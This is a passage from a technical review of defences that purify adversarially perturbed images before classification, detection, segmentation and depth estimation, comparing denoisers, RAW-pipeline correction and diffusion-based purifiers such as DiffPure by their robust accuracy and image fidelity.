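The error was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was close to that of the uncorrected attack and much higher than the error from random noise. The U-Net had removed only part of each perturbation, and the rest probably still lined up with the network's weights. Small changes aligned with the weights add up, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain why attacks work.

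Liao and colleagues therefore changed the loss. Their representation-guided denoiser has the same U-Net structure, but its training penalises the difference between the classifier's responses to the two images:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert$$

Accuracy on the same attacked images rose from 13.8% to 69.2% when f_l was the classifier's final scores, and accuracy on clean images was 76.2%. The denoiser also protected a different classifier, a ResNet, almost as well as a denoiser trained for that ResNet (71.7% against 72.9%). A related version came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition on adversarial defences.

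The denoiser works less well as image correction. The denoised images differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images did. The denoiser removed some of the perturbation, but it also added a pattern that pushed the classifier towards the right answer. Liao and colleagues called it an "anti-adversarial transformer" for this reason. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds something similar in recent purifiers, which mostly smooth or redirect a perturbation and seldom restore the original response.

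The denoiser is now outdated because attacks that take a trained denoiser into account have since defeated it, and newer purifiers often use diffusion models. But the result about pixel loss remains relevant, because some studies still train correctors with that loss.

### A purifier trained without labels

Liao and colleagues' loss depends on the responses of a classifier's top layers, which suit classification and may discard what other tasks need. Naseer and colleagues wanted a purifier that did not depend on any one task. They used 25,000 COCO images without their labels, and repeated five steps:

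1. Take a clean image x and add a little random noise, so that its features differ slightly from the start.
2. Move the pixels to push the features further from those of the clean image, keeping every change within the budget ε.
3. Pass the resulting image x′ through the purifier P.
4. Adjust the purifier to reduce a loss that compares P(x′) with x.
5. Adjust a second network, the critic C, to tell clean images from purified ones.

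The features come from a middle layer of VGG-16, an image classifier that stays fixed throughout. If F gives those features, the attack in step 2 looks for

$$\max_{x'} \; \lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

This attack distorts the edge, texture and shape features that many networks rely on, whereas an ordinary attack pushes an image across one classifier's boundary between two labels. Naseer and colleagues chose the middle layer because its perturbations transferred best to other networks. They suggest that early layers respond to very simple patterns, while late ones are too specific to the labels. The perturbations are made without a detector, yet at a budget of 16/255 they cut the mAP@50 of Mask R-CNN, which detects and outlines objects, from 59.5% to 9.7%. The method still depends on labels indirectly, because VGG-16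 learned its features from ImageNet's labels.

The purifier's loss has three terms:

$$L_P = \lambda\,\lVert F(P(x')) - F(x)\rVert + \gamma\,\lVert P(x') - x\rVert_2 - \alpha \log \sigma\big(C(P(x')) - C(x)\big)$$

The first term, the feature loss, undoes the distortion that the attack created. The second, the pixel loss, keeps the output close to the original and encourages smoothness. The third, the realism loss, uses a critic that scores how real each image looks. The function σ maps the difference between two scores to the range from 0 to 1, and the loss falls as the purified image's score rises relative to the clean image's. This term restores fine texture that the other terms would leave blurred, though the realistic texture may not match the original photograph.

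Naseer and colleagues set the loss weights λ to 1, γ to 0.01 and α to 0.005. Because the terms differ in natural size, removing a term shows its importance better than its weight does. Training never reached a useful state without the feature loss, while removing the pixel loss made results only slightly worse. Naseer and colleagues left out the direct connection from input to output that Liao and colleagues had used, because it could carry the perturbation straight through.

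### Results on the three tasks

For the main comparison, Naseer and colleagues used an attack that trains a separate network to generate perturbations. The attacker trained this network against one classifier and used its perturbations on other networks, without knowing about the purifier. The table gives percentages for the attack network trained on ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The classification score is accuracy, and the scores for Mask R-CNN are mAP@50.

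| Task | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked | Attacked, JPEG quality 75 | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 18.6 | 96.0 |
| Object detection | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 50.3 |
| Instance segmentation | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 47.3 |

The purifier helped greatly on all three tasks. JPEG compression hardly helped on segmentation or object detection, and it made classification worse. This attack is much stronger than the faint perturbations Nguyen and colleagues corrected.

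Purification restored classification to 98% of its clean score, but it restored detection and segmentation, which depend on location, to only 84% and 83%. More than half of the remaining shortfall in detection and segmentation probably came from the purifier, which lowered each score by 5.5 points even on unattacked images. The purifier was trained on COCO, which also supplied the detection test images, so unfamiliar images are an unlikely cause. However, the classification images were unusually easy, with 97.8% classified correctly before any attack. On the full ImageNet validation set, a version of the purifier that first adds a random step lowered a ResNet-152's clean accuracy from 78.3% to about 73.5%, so the gap between the tasks may be smaller than it appears in the table.

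The experiment tested one purifier on several tasks, but only partly tested whether the same corrected image works for more than one task. The classification images came from a different collection. The detection and segmentation scores come closest to showing that one corrected image can serve two tasks, but the same network produced both scores.

Naseer and colleagues tested better-informed attackers only on classification. In one test, the attacker knew the purifier's training data and method, trained a local copy, and built the attack through that copy. The attack succeeded on 16% to 19% of images against one adversarially trained classifier. The same kind of attack had succeeded on 17.8% when the attacker did not account for the purifier. Knowing the method therefore barely helped the attacker, which may mean that the purifier was hard to attack or that the attacker used that knowledge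 poorly.

In the other test, the attacker had access to the purifier itself, and the ResNet-152 still classified about 63% of the images correctly. But the attack took only ten steps and aimed for one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than getting any wrong label. The test is weak evidence that the purifier protects classification and no evidence that it protects detection or segmentation.

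Naseer and colleagues measured two of the three criteria for a corrected image, label recovery and usability. For the third, image quality, they showed sample pictures but did not report PSNR or SSIM. The lower detection scores on clean images suggest that the purifier changes some of the detail that a detector uses, but they do not measure how visible those changes are.

### Correction through a simulated camera

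*All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) tests a different corrector on the same three kinds of task. A digital camera's sensor records a RAW image, which has only one colour at each pixel because the light passes through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. The camera then fills in the missing colours and adjusts white balance and contrast to produce an ordinary picture. An attacker alters the finished picture, so the perturbation doesn't correspond to anything a sensor would record.

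The corrector takes the attacked picture I′ back to an estimated RAW image and develops it again. A network F makes the RAW estimate. A second network G and a conventional, hand-tuned pipeline S each turn that estimate into a picture, and the output is a weighted average of the two:

$$I = \omega\,G(F(I')) + (1-\omega)\,S(F(I')), \qquad \omega = 0.7$$

G is better at suppressing the perturbation, and S is better at keeping fine detail. S also has no usable gradients, which makes it harder for an attacker to work backwards through the corrector. Both networks learned from 20,000 pairs of RAW and finished photographs, without any attacked images. When Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on artificial RAW images instead of real sensor data, accuracy under a PGD attack on ImageNet fell from 66% to 47%.

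The table compares correctors under PGD attacks at 4/255, where the attacker again ignores the correction. Pixel deflection, one of the competing methods, replaces some pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the image.

| Correction | ImageNet accuracy | COCO segmentation, mIoU | Pascal VOC detection, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 21.7 | 6.2 | 33.5 |
| Representation-guided denoiser | 50.1 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
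| Pixel deflection | 34.9 | 42.3 | 47.2 |
| Random resizing and padding | 27.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| RAW pipeline | 66.2 | 49.6 | 60.2 |

The RAW pipeline did best on every task. Pixel deflection was 15 points behind the denoiser on classification but slightly ahead of it on segmentation and detection, so the classification ranking does not hold for the other tasks. The denoiser's scores may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues describe all the competing methods as needing no attacked images for training, while Liao and colleagues designed the denoiser to learn from such images. The comparison also omits each model's scores on clean images and on uncorrected attacked images, so readers cannot work out how much of the damage each method repaired.

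Random resizing and padding enlarges or shrinks the picture by a random amount and places it at a random position inside a blank border. A classifier can still label a dog correctly after this change, because the label doesn't depend on the dog's size or position. Detectors and segmentation models, however, output positions, which now refer to the moved picture. Zhang and colleagues left the method out of detection and segmentation because "it destroys the semantic structure". In principle, a program could record the random numbers and move each box back, but shrinking the picture would still have removed detail needed to detect small objects.

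Zhang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, BPDA, only on classification. BPDA runs the corrector normally but replaces it with a simple approximation when computing gradients. Under this attack, accuracy was 38.9% with the RAW pipeline and 0.03% with the representation-guided denoiser.

The best strength of correction may also differ between tasks. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) allows for this in classifying and segmenting images taken from the air or from space. It uses one diffusion model per dataset, but chooses how much noise to add by using an FID ranking that takes the task into account.

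### Detection with newer models

A small experiment shows that a corrector can improve a detector's rough detections while damaging its precise ones. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) added Perlin noise, a smooth, natural-looking pattern from computer graphics, to 999 COCO pictures containing vehicles. They then cleaned the pictures with a very simple autoencoder and ran the YOLOv5 detector on them.

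| Score | Clean | Attacked | Corrected | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP, thresholds 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.2890 | 0.1640 | 0.1700 | 5% |
| mAP@50 | 0.4860 | 0.2780 | 0.3080 | 14% |
| mAP@75 | 0.3000 | 0.1680 | 0.1600 | None |

Song and colleagues report a 3.7% recovery in mAP, but that figure is relative to the attacked score. The attack lowered mAP by 0.1250 and the correction regained 0.0060, about 5% of the loss. At the stricter threshold, the corrected images did worse than the attacked ones. Song and colleagues attribute this to fine detail lost inside the autoencoder, which halves the image's width and height and then enlarges it.

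The result gives little evidence of what a better corrector could do. The autoencoder was trained with only a pixel loss, which Liao and colleagues had shown to be inadequate eight years earlier. It was also trained only on clean pictures, so it never had to remove a perturbation during training. Song and colleagues did not test it on clean pictures, which would have separated the harm done by blurring from that done by leftover noise.

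A stronger result for detection comes from work on a related problem, backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model so that it misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger appears in the picture. *ODPure* (2026) corrupts each incoming image in several ways, such as adding noise or blur, then reconstructs it and selects among the results. Under one such attack on COCO, this raised a detector's mAP from 0.4% to 52.0%. Input cleaning can therefore preserve many objects at once, but a perturbation computed for each image may be harder to remove than a trigger, which is a fixed pattern planted in advance.

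### Driving and distance

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for correcting adversarial images on two driving tasks. These were finding stop signs with the YOLOv8 detector and estimating the distance to the car in front with the model from OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. The methods included median blurring, random changes such as resizing and padding, and repair with a diffusion model.

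Diffusion repair worked very well on stop signs. On images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, it raised mAP@50 from 72.7% to 97.8%, compared with 85.5% for median blurring. A stop sign is a large, standard object, and mAP@50 counts a loosely placed box as correct.

Distance estimates were harder to correct. The table gives the average error in metres, measured against the model's own estimate for the unattacked frame. A positive error means the car seems farther away than it did in that frame. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Gaussian noise barely disturbs the model, so it shows how each corrector alone changes the estimate.

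| Correction | Noise, 0–20 m | Noise, 60–80 m | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | +0.14 | +34.45 | +8.49 |
| Median blurring | −0.02 | −1.89 | +25.57 | +2.20 |
| Random changes | +4.51 | −24.18 | +5.04 | −21.25 |
| Diffusion repair | −1.06 | −5.27 | +4.98 | −3.77 |

At close range, random changes and diffusion repair both cut the attack's error from over 34 metres to about 5. But after random changes, the errors were almost the same whether the image had plain noise or an Auto-PGD attack added, so most of the remaining error must come from the correction. The random changes made near cars seem farther away and distant cars much nearer, as if every estimate had moved towards the middle of the range. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure at long range to the few pixels a distant car occupies, which a random change can easily distort or erase.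 Resizing may also cause errors directly, because a car's size in the picture is a clue to its distance.

Diffusion repair has a milder form of the same problem. Beyond 20 metres, it made cars seem a few metres nearer than they were, whether or not there had been a real attack. That is usually safer than the error caused by the attack, but it could cause needless braking. The figures are averages of positive and negative errors, which can cancel out, so individual frames may have been further off. The repair took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 30 to 60 metres. Simple image processing took about 20 milliseconds.

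*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the misalignment that random resizing and padding cause. The method makes copies of the image shifted by a few pixels in every direction, computes a network's features for each copy, shifts the features back by the same amount, and averages them. The image's content lines up again, while the effects of the perturbation differ from copy to copy and partly cancel. If those effects are roughly unrelated, averaging N copies reduces them by a factor of about √N. Shifts of up to three pixels each way give 49 copies, which reduces the effects by a factor of about seven.

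At best, this method recovered 68.3% of the accuracy lost in estimating depth from one image, 71.9% in estimating depth from a pair of images, and 29.2% in tracking motion between video frames. The recovery varied with the attack and the model. The method produces no cleaned image, so it protects only the network that runs it.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that an attacker can also distort depth estimates by engraving two scratches on a transparent camera cover. The scratches spread bright lights, such as headlights, into streaks across the image. At night, they shifted one model's estimate of a vehicle's distance by up to 32% of the true value. A corrector like the RAW pipeline may not remove these streaks, because it relies on the perturbation being absent from the sensor data, and the streaks are light that reached the sensor.

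## Correction by adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

The diffusion repair in those driving tests is one of a family of methods that correct images using a model trained to remove random noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces DiffPure, which adds enough noise to an attacked image to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. DiffPure needs no attacked images for training and no change to the classifier. Its main weakness is that the noise also masks part of the picture, and much of the later work tries to preserve more of the picture.

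### How DiffPure works

To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise of known strength to clean pictures and teach a network to estimate what they added. A diffusion time t sets the strength, from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (almost pure noise). To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway, at a chosen time t*, from a noisy copy of the attacked image:

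$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

Here x_a is the attacked image and ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The factor α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows, so the picture fades while the noise gets stronger. A noise schedule β determines how fast this happens:

$$\alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}, \qquad \beta(t) = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,t$$

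The second stage runs the model back from t* to 0 in small steps of h = 0.001. Each step computes

$$x(t-h) = x(t) + h\,\beta(t)\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}x(t) + s_\theta(x(t),t)\Big] + \sqrt{h\,\beta(t)}\,z$$

The network outputs the score s_θ, which gives the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable. The ½x(t) term restores the contrast that the first stage took away, the score removes noise, and z is a small amount of fresh noise. The classifier then labels the picture at t = 0.

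For ImageNet, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.15. With the usual end values for this schedule, 0.1 and 20, the integral is 0.1 × 0.15 + 19.9 × 0.15²/2, or about 0.239. That makes α about 0.787, and the first stage becomes

$$x(0.15) \approx 0.887\,x_a + 0.461\,\epsilon$$

The model scales pixel values to between −1 and 1, so one unit equals 127.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 59 steps. The attack is faded by the same factor as the picture, so an attack with a budget of 4/255 changes a value by at most 3.5 steps. The noise is typically about 17 times as large.

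Noise of this size hides the perturbation at any single pixel but not across the whole image. Suppose the attack moves all 196,608 values of a 256-by-256 image by the full 4 steps. The noisy versions of the attacked and clean images are still about 27 standard deviations apart along the direction of the perturbation, so a program given the exact pattern could easily find it. The diffusion model isn't given the pattern. It was trained only on clean pictures with random noise added, and it tends to remove the perturbation as if it were more random noise. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images can only become more alike as t* grows, but they don't derive a t* at which the attack is gone and the picture is still intact.

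They tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks used in the benchmark by Croce and colleagues. When the attack targeted only the classifier, at 4/255 on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classified 67.0% of the purified images correctly, against 67.8% of purified clean images. When the attack targeted the purifier as well, accuracy fell to 40.9%, slightly above the 37.9% of the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. This second attack averaged its gradients over 20 random runs of the purifier, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), because the gradient from a single run depends heavily on the noise drawn.

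Part of DiffPure's robustness comes from this randomness. Nie and colleagues tried a version whose second stage adds no fresh noise, so it always takes the same path from the same starting point. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 89.0% to 90.8%. The fresh noise therefore seems to help mainly by making the attacker's calculation harder.

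### How much noise to add

*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives results for DiffPure at three values of t*. The classifier is a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The attack is PGD at 4/255 with 20 steps and EOT, using approximate gradients through the purifier. The robust figures come from 512 images. The second column, calculated from the noise schedule, gives the standard deviation of the noise after the picture is rescaled to full contrast.

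| t* | Noise, in steps of 255 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92 | 73.96% | 40.63% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 157 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 259 | 61.71% | 41.67% | 68% |

The last column divides robust accuracy by standard accuracy, which gives roughly the share of still-recognisable images that also withstand the attack. This helps to separate the effect of any remaining attack from the loss of content that the classifier needs, which lowers standard accuracy even on images nobody has attacked. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the share by 11 percentage points and lowered standard accuracy only slightly. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 hardly changed the share, but standard accuracy fell by 11 points. Robust accuracy therefore fell at 0.4 because the images had become harder to recognise, not because more of the attack remained.

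The quotient is only a rough guide, because it also rises if an attack works badly against a particular purifier and falls if purification damages attacked pictures more than clean ones. The figures are also inconsistent with the original results. Nie and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 67.79% at t* = 0.15, while Pei and colleagues report 73.96% at 0.2, although more noise should lower accuracy. The two implementations must differ, so the three rows are best compared with each other.

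The best t* depends on the attack, so an operator who doesn't know which attack was used has to guess the value. In Nie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the t* that gave the highest robust accuracy ranged from 0.075 to 0.15. The largest value was for an attack that shifts pixels sideways instead of changing their colours.

Nie and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the purified picture x̂ can be from the clean original x. With high probability,

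$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \lVert \epsilon_a \rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\,C_s, \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$$

The first term is the size of the perturbation, C_δ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and C_s is an upper limit on the size of the score. The last two terms grow with t* and represent the damage from adding noise. But the overall limit is lowest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adding noise. In the ImageNet example above, the second term alone is about 23 times the first.

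### What too much noise destroys

Fine detail disappears first, because the noise is equally strong at every scale while most of the contrast in a photograph lies in large shapes. At t* = 0.15, the noise on a single pixel value has a standard deviation of about 66 steps relative to the picture, enough to hide a hair or a blade of grass. The standard deviation falls to about 4 steps when the noise is averaged over a 16 by 16 pixel patch, so the brightness of the patch survives. At t* = 0.4, the noise on the same patch is about 16 steps, and a small object that differs only slightly from its background may be lost too. With still more noise, even the large shapes that identify the class disappear.

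The diffusion model replaces lost detail with plausible detail, so the image may not look damaged. Fur may come back as different fur, and a small object may turn into background. *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, by Park, Park and colleagues, shows two clean photographs that were misclassified after DiffPure altered them. In one, a soap bubble vanished and the classifier labelled the image "obelisk". In the other, the texture of a terrapin changed and the label became "mud turtle".

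Some features survive more noise than others. Nie and colleagues purified photographs of faces at t* = 0.4 and 0.5 for two classifiers, one that detects glasses and one that detects smiles. Raising t* to 0.5 left standard accuracy for glasses almost unchanged (93.9% and 93.8%) but lowered it for smiles from 89.8% to 87.6%. Under a BPDA attack with EOT at 16/255, robust accuracy for smiles rose from 55.7% to 59.1%. The extra noise thus removed more of the attack, but also more of the detail needed to recognize a smile. Someone using the faces for another purpose, such as telling two people apart, might need a lower t* than is suitable for either classifier.

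### Keeping selected parts of the input

DiffPure uses the attacked image only to make the noisy starting point. Pei and colleagues' method also uses it at every later step, because some of its content is nearly undamaged. The method splits the image into waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine ripples. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall), and the phases hold most of the information about shape and position. Across several attacks and classifiers, Pei and colleagues found that perturbations damaged both amplitude and phase more in the finer, higher-frequency waves.

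Each denoising step therefore includes some extra work:

1. Estimate the finished picture from the current noisy one.
2. Split both this estimate and the attacked input into waves.
3. Give the estimate's low-frequency waves the amplitudes of the input.
4. Keep the estimate's low-frequency phases within a small range around those of the input.
5. Put the waves back together and use the result to take the next step.

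The method lets the phases vary somewhat because attacks disturb them slightly even at low frequencies, and copying them exactly would bring back part of the perturbation. The diffusion model still redraws all the fine detail, whereas JPEG compression only removes some of it.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, choose what to keep by location. They run the classifier on the attacked image and record where its internal activations are strongest. Pixels where the activation exceeds a threshold form a mask. The method adds strong noise inside the mask and weak noise elsewhere. The diffusion model begins by denoising only the masked area, as if filling a hole in the picture. Once the noise there has fallen to the level outside, the model denoises the whole picture. To keep the filled area consistent with its surroundings, the method repeatedly adds some noise back and removes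 it in one step.

The table compares both methods with DiffPure under the PGD attack described above. *Divide and Conquer* gives the budget as 8/255, but its scores for DiffPure and the adversarially trained models are identical to those in the frequency paper, which gives 4/255. The smaller budget is probably correct, because the scores of the adversarially trained models are close to those Nie and colleagues measured at 4/255.

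| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 66% |
| Selected frequencies | 71.88% | 59.77% | 83% |
| Different noise by region | 74.51% | 60.06% | 81% |

The frequency method gained 11.5 points of robust accuracy and lost one point of standard accuracy, so its advantage doesn't come from making clean pictures easier to recognise, even though it was designed to preserve content. The attacker probably has less room to steer the denoising towards a different picture when the input fixes the broad shapes. Results on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255, fit this explanation. Copying the amplitudes alone raised robust accuracy from 71.7% to 77.4% but lowered standard accuracy from 91.8% to 89.1%. Restricting the phases as well preserved more of the content, bringing standard accuracy back to 92.2%, and left robust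 accuracy unchanged. However, the method would copy back any perturbation that an attacker managed to place in the low-frequency amplitudes.

The region-wise method has standard accuracy close to DiffPure's at t* = 0.2, but its robust accuracy is 19 points higher, which suggests that it removes the attack better. Compared with DiffPure at t* = 0.4, its standard accuracy is nearly 13 points higher because it changes the rest of the picture less. However, it adds the strongest noise to the areas the classifier relies on most, which are usually in the main object, such as a dog. The diffusion model then redraws the dog and leaves the background close to the original. This suits label recovery, but not someone who wants an accurate picture of the dog. The mask also comes from one classifier's response to an attacked image, and another program may depend on different areas.

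*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the JPEG corrector) increases the noise for the whole picture and corrects the result during denoising. The correction moves the picture toward a ring-shaped region around the input, where its distance from the input is between a lower and an upper limit. If the output is closer than the lower limit, it is likely to keep the attacker's label, and if it is farther than the upper limit, it may show something else. A purifier can calculate this distance without knowing the true label, whereas methods that steer the denoising with a classifier risk following the wrong label.

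NADD reached 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous best. A difference that small would be hard to distinguish from chance on the 512 images that such tests often use. The gain in speed is clearer, as NADD needs 29 denoising steps and 1.08 seconds per image, versus 4.13 seconds for DiffPure on the same hardware.

### Cleaning the image before adding noise

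PuriFlow (Park et al., ICCV 2025) improves the attacked image before the diffusion model receives it. It passes the image through a super-resolution network, which doubles its width and height and fills in detail, then shrinks it to its original size and runs DiffPure. Park and colleagues reason that diffusion models are not trained on attacked images, so they estimate the score more accurately when the starting image is closer to a clean one.

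Super-resolution and diffusion also repair different damage. Park and colleagues compared the responses of a VGG-19 network to corrected and original images. Super-resolution did more than diffusion to restore the responses of the early layers, which detect edges and simple textures. Using more diffusion did not restore them as well.

They tested the two parts separately on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using a PGD attack of size 4/255 that did not account for the correction. They set t* to only 0.01, which adds noise of about 6/255, barely more than the attack.

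| Correction | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 0.00% |
| Super-resolution only | 73.68% | 30.70% |
| Diffusion only | 74.52% | 38.37% |
| Both | 74.00% | 49.92% |

Adding super-resolution to diffusion lowered standard accuracy by half a point and raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points, so here it mainly removed more of the attack. It took about 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 1.08 for the diffusion. Super-resolution may not be essential, though. With t* at 0.09 and a PGD attack that again targeted only the classifier, robust accuracy was 68.75% with the ESRGAN super-resolution network and 68.63% when wavelet denoising, a much older technique, replaced it.

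PuriFlow raised standard accuracy from DiffPure's 67.79% to 71.68%, and robust accuracy from 40.93% to 52.92% against AutoAttack at 4/255 carried out through the whole system. Part of this gain comes from preserving more of the image's content, since PuriFlow added slightly less noise (t* of 0.13 instead of 0.15). If the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack had stayed at DiffPure's 60%, the higher standard accuracy would have added only about 2 points of robust accuracy. The other 10 or so points reflect better resistance to the attack.

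Park and colleagues applied super-resolution up to three times without diffusion. Robust accuracy rose and then levelled off, while the images became less similar to the originals and standard accuracy fell.

### Adjusting the picture step by step

Two methods from 2026 keep the attacked image as the working picture and change it gradually. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, combine what a diffusion model produces at several noise levels. In the two-level version, each round makes a slightly noisy copy and a very noisy copy of the current picture, and the model denoises each in a single step. The slightly noisy copy gives a fine estimate u_f, which keeps detail but may also keep part of the attack. The very noisy copy gives a coarse estimate u_c, which is smoother and safer. TARO then moves the picture a little towards the target

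$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

and starts the next round. With γ = 0 the target is the coarse estimate, and with γ = 1 it is the fine one. A γ above 1 exaggerates whatever the fine estimate has and the coarse one lacks.

Wesego and Rooshenas varied γ on CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack with EOT at 8/255.

| γ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.28% | 73.56% | 89% |
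| 1.0 | 91.46% | 85.93% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 93.09% | 87.04% | 94% |
| 2.0 | 92.96% | 79.68% | 86% |
| 3.0 | 91.46% | 55.79% | 61% |

As γ increased from 0.5 to 1.5, robust accuracy rose by 13.5 points. About 10 of those points match the rise in standard accuracy, so most of the gain came from restoring content. Between 1.5 and 3, standard accuracy hardly fell, but robust accuracy dropped by 31 points, presumably because the exaggerated detail included the perturbation.

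In the main comparison, two-level TARO reached a robust accuracy of 88.27%, against 51.25% for DiffPure under the same attack. That attack used only a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. When AutoAttack used gradients through the full process, TARO's accuracy fell to 71.09%, though this test covered only 128 images. The basic method also did worse than DiffPure against PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, reaching 69.21% against DiffPure's 82.11%. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two estimates raised TARO's figure to 88.99%, which suggests that the difference between them is not always a reliable guide to the missing detail.

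*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how the parts of an image relate to each other. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that hides some square patches of an image and rebuilds them from the visible ones. The network's attention weights show how much each visible patch contributes to the rebuilt ones. In one clean photograph of a tape with holes, the network rebuilt a hidden hole mainly from another hole and the surrounding patches. After an attack, it relied on distant patches with different colours and shapes, although the photograph looked almost the same.

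The ideal correction would restore the attention weights of the clean image, but the clean image is not available. Dou and colleagues reduce the network's reconstruction error L_rec instead:

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{rec}(x^{s-1})),\ \eta\big)$$

The method uses PGD to repair the image, taking steps of size λ that lower the error and limiting the changes with a threshold η. It therefore can't alter the scene as much as DiffPure can.

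To justify the substitution, Dou and colleagues prove that a large change in attention raises the reconstruction error. They also measured both quantities on 100 attacked images from each of three datasets and found that they fell as the correction proceeded. These results support the approach, but they don't show that the two goals are equivalent, which the formula implies. Smoothing a picture can make it easier to rebuild, which lowers the error without restoring the original detail.

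The method was tested with the masked autoencoder and with MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also works on masked patches. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a 200-step PGD attack at 8/255 with EOT and exact gradients. DiffPure was tested on a larger classifier than the other methods.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% |
| AMRM-Pure, masked autoencoder | 88.57% | 40.53% |
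| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | 92.03% | 50.57% |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% |

The version with the plain autoencoder did slightly worse than DiffPure, so restoring the relations between patches was not enough by itself. The version with MaskDiT had robust accuracy 8 points above DiffPure's at nearly the same standard accuracy, so that gain came from resisting the attack. Comparisons with the other methods are much less certain because the attacks differ widely. For example, DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 ranges from 42% in this test to 71% in the original AutoAttack test.

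Fine-tuning added another 11.6 points of robust accuracy but only 1.1 points of standard accuracy. It trains the purifier with a classification loss, which rewards any change that leads the classifier to the right label, even if that change doesn't restore the picture. As with Liao and colleagues' denoiser, the higher accuracy may therefore come with a less faithful picture.

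## Whether corrected images are closer to the originals

Standard and robust accuracy measure how many labels a purifier recovers, but not how closely the purified images match the originals. Liu and Wei measured the distance between purified images and their clean originals, and found that diffusion purification moves attacked images further from the originals, even though the classifier then labels them correctly much more often. Papers on newer purifiers nevertheless report gains in image quality. Much of this conflict comes from the papers comparing different things.

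### Distances before and after purification

Nie and colleagues described DiffPure as recovering the clean image. If it does, the purified image should be at least as close to the clean image x as the attacked image x + δ was:

$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - x \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert$$

Liu and Wei tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked each one with PGD at 8/255, using exact gradients through the purifier, and purified it at t* = 0.1. They tried three versions of the purifier. The standard version adds noise to the image and draws fresh noise at every denoising step. The reverse-only version denoises the attacked image without adding noise first. The DDIM version draws no fresh noise while denoising. In the table, the arrows go from the attacked image's value to the purified image's value, and the PSNR values are calculated from the distances.

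| Version | ℓ2 distance to the original | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.077 → 3.641 | 34.2 → 23.6 dB | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 → 3.078 | 33.7 → 25.1 dB | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 → 2.810 | 34.2 → 25.9 dB | 0.964 → 0.869 |

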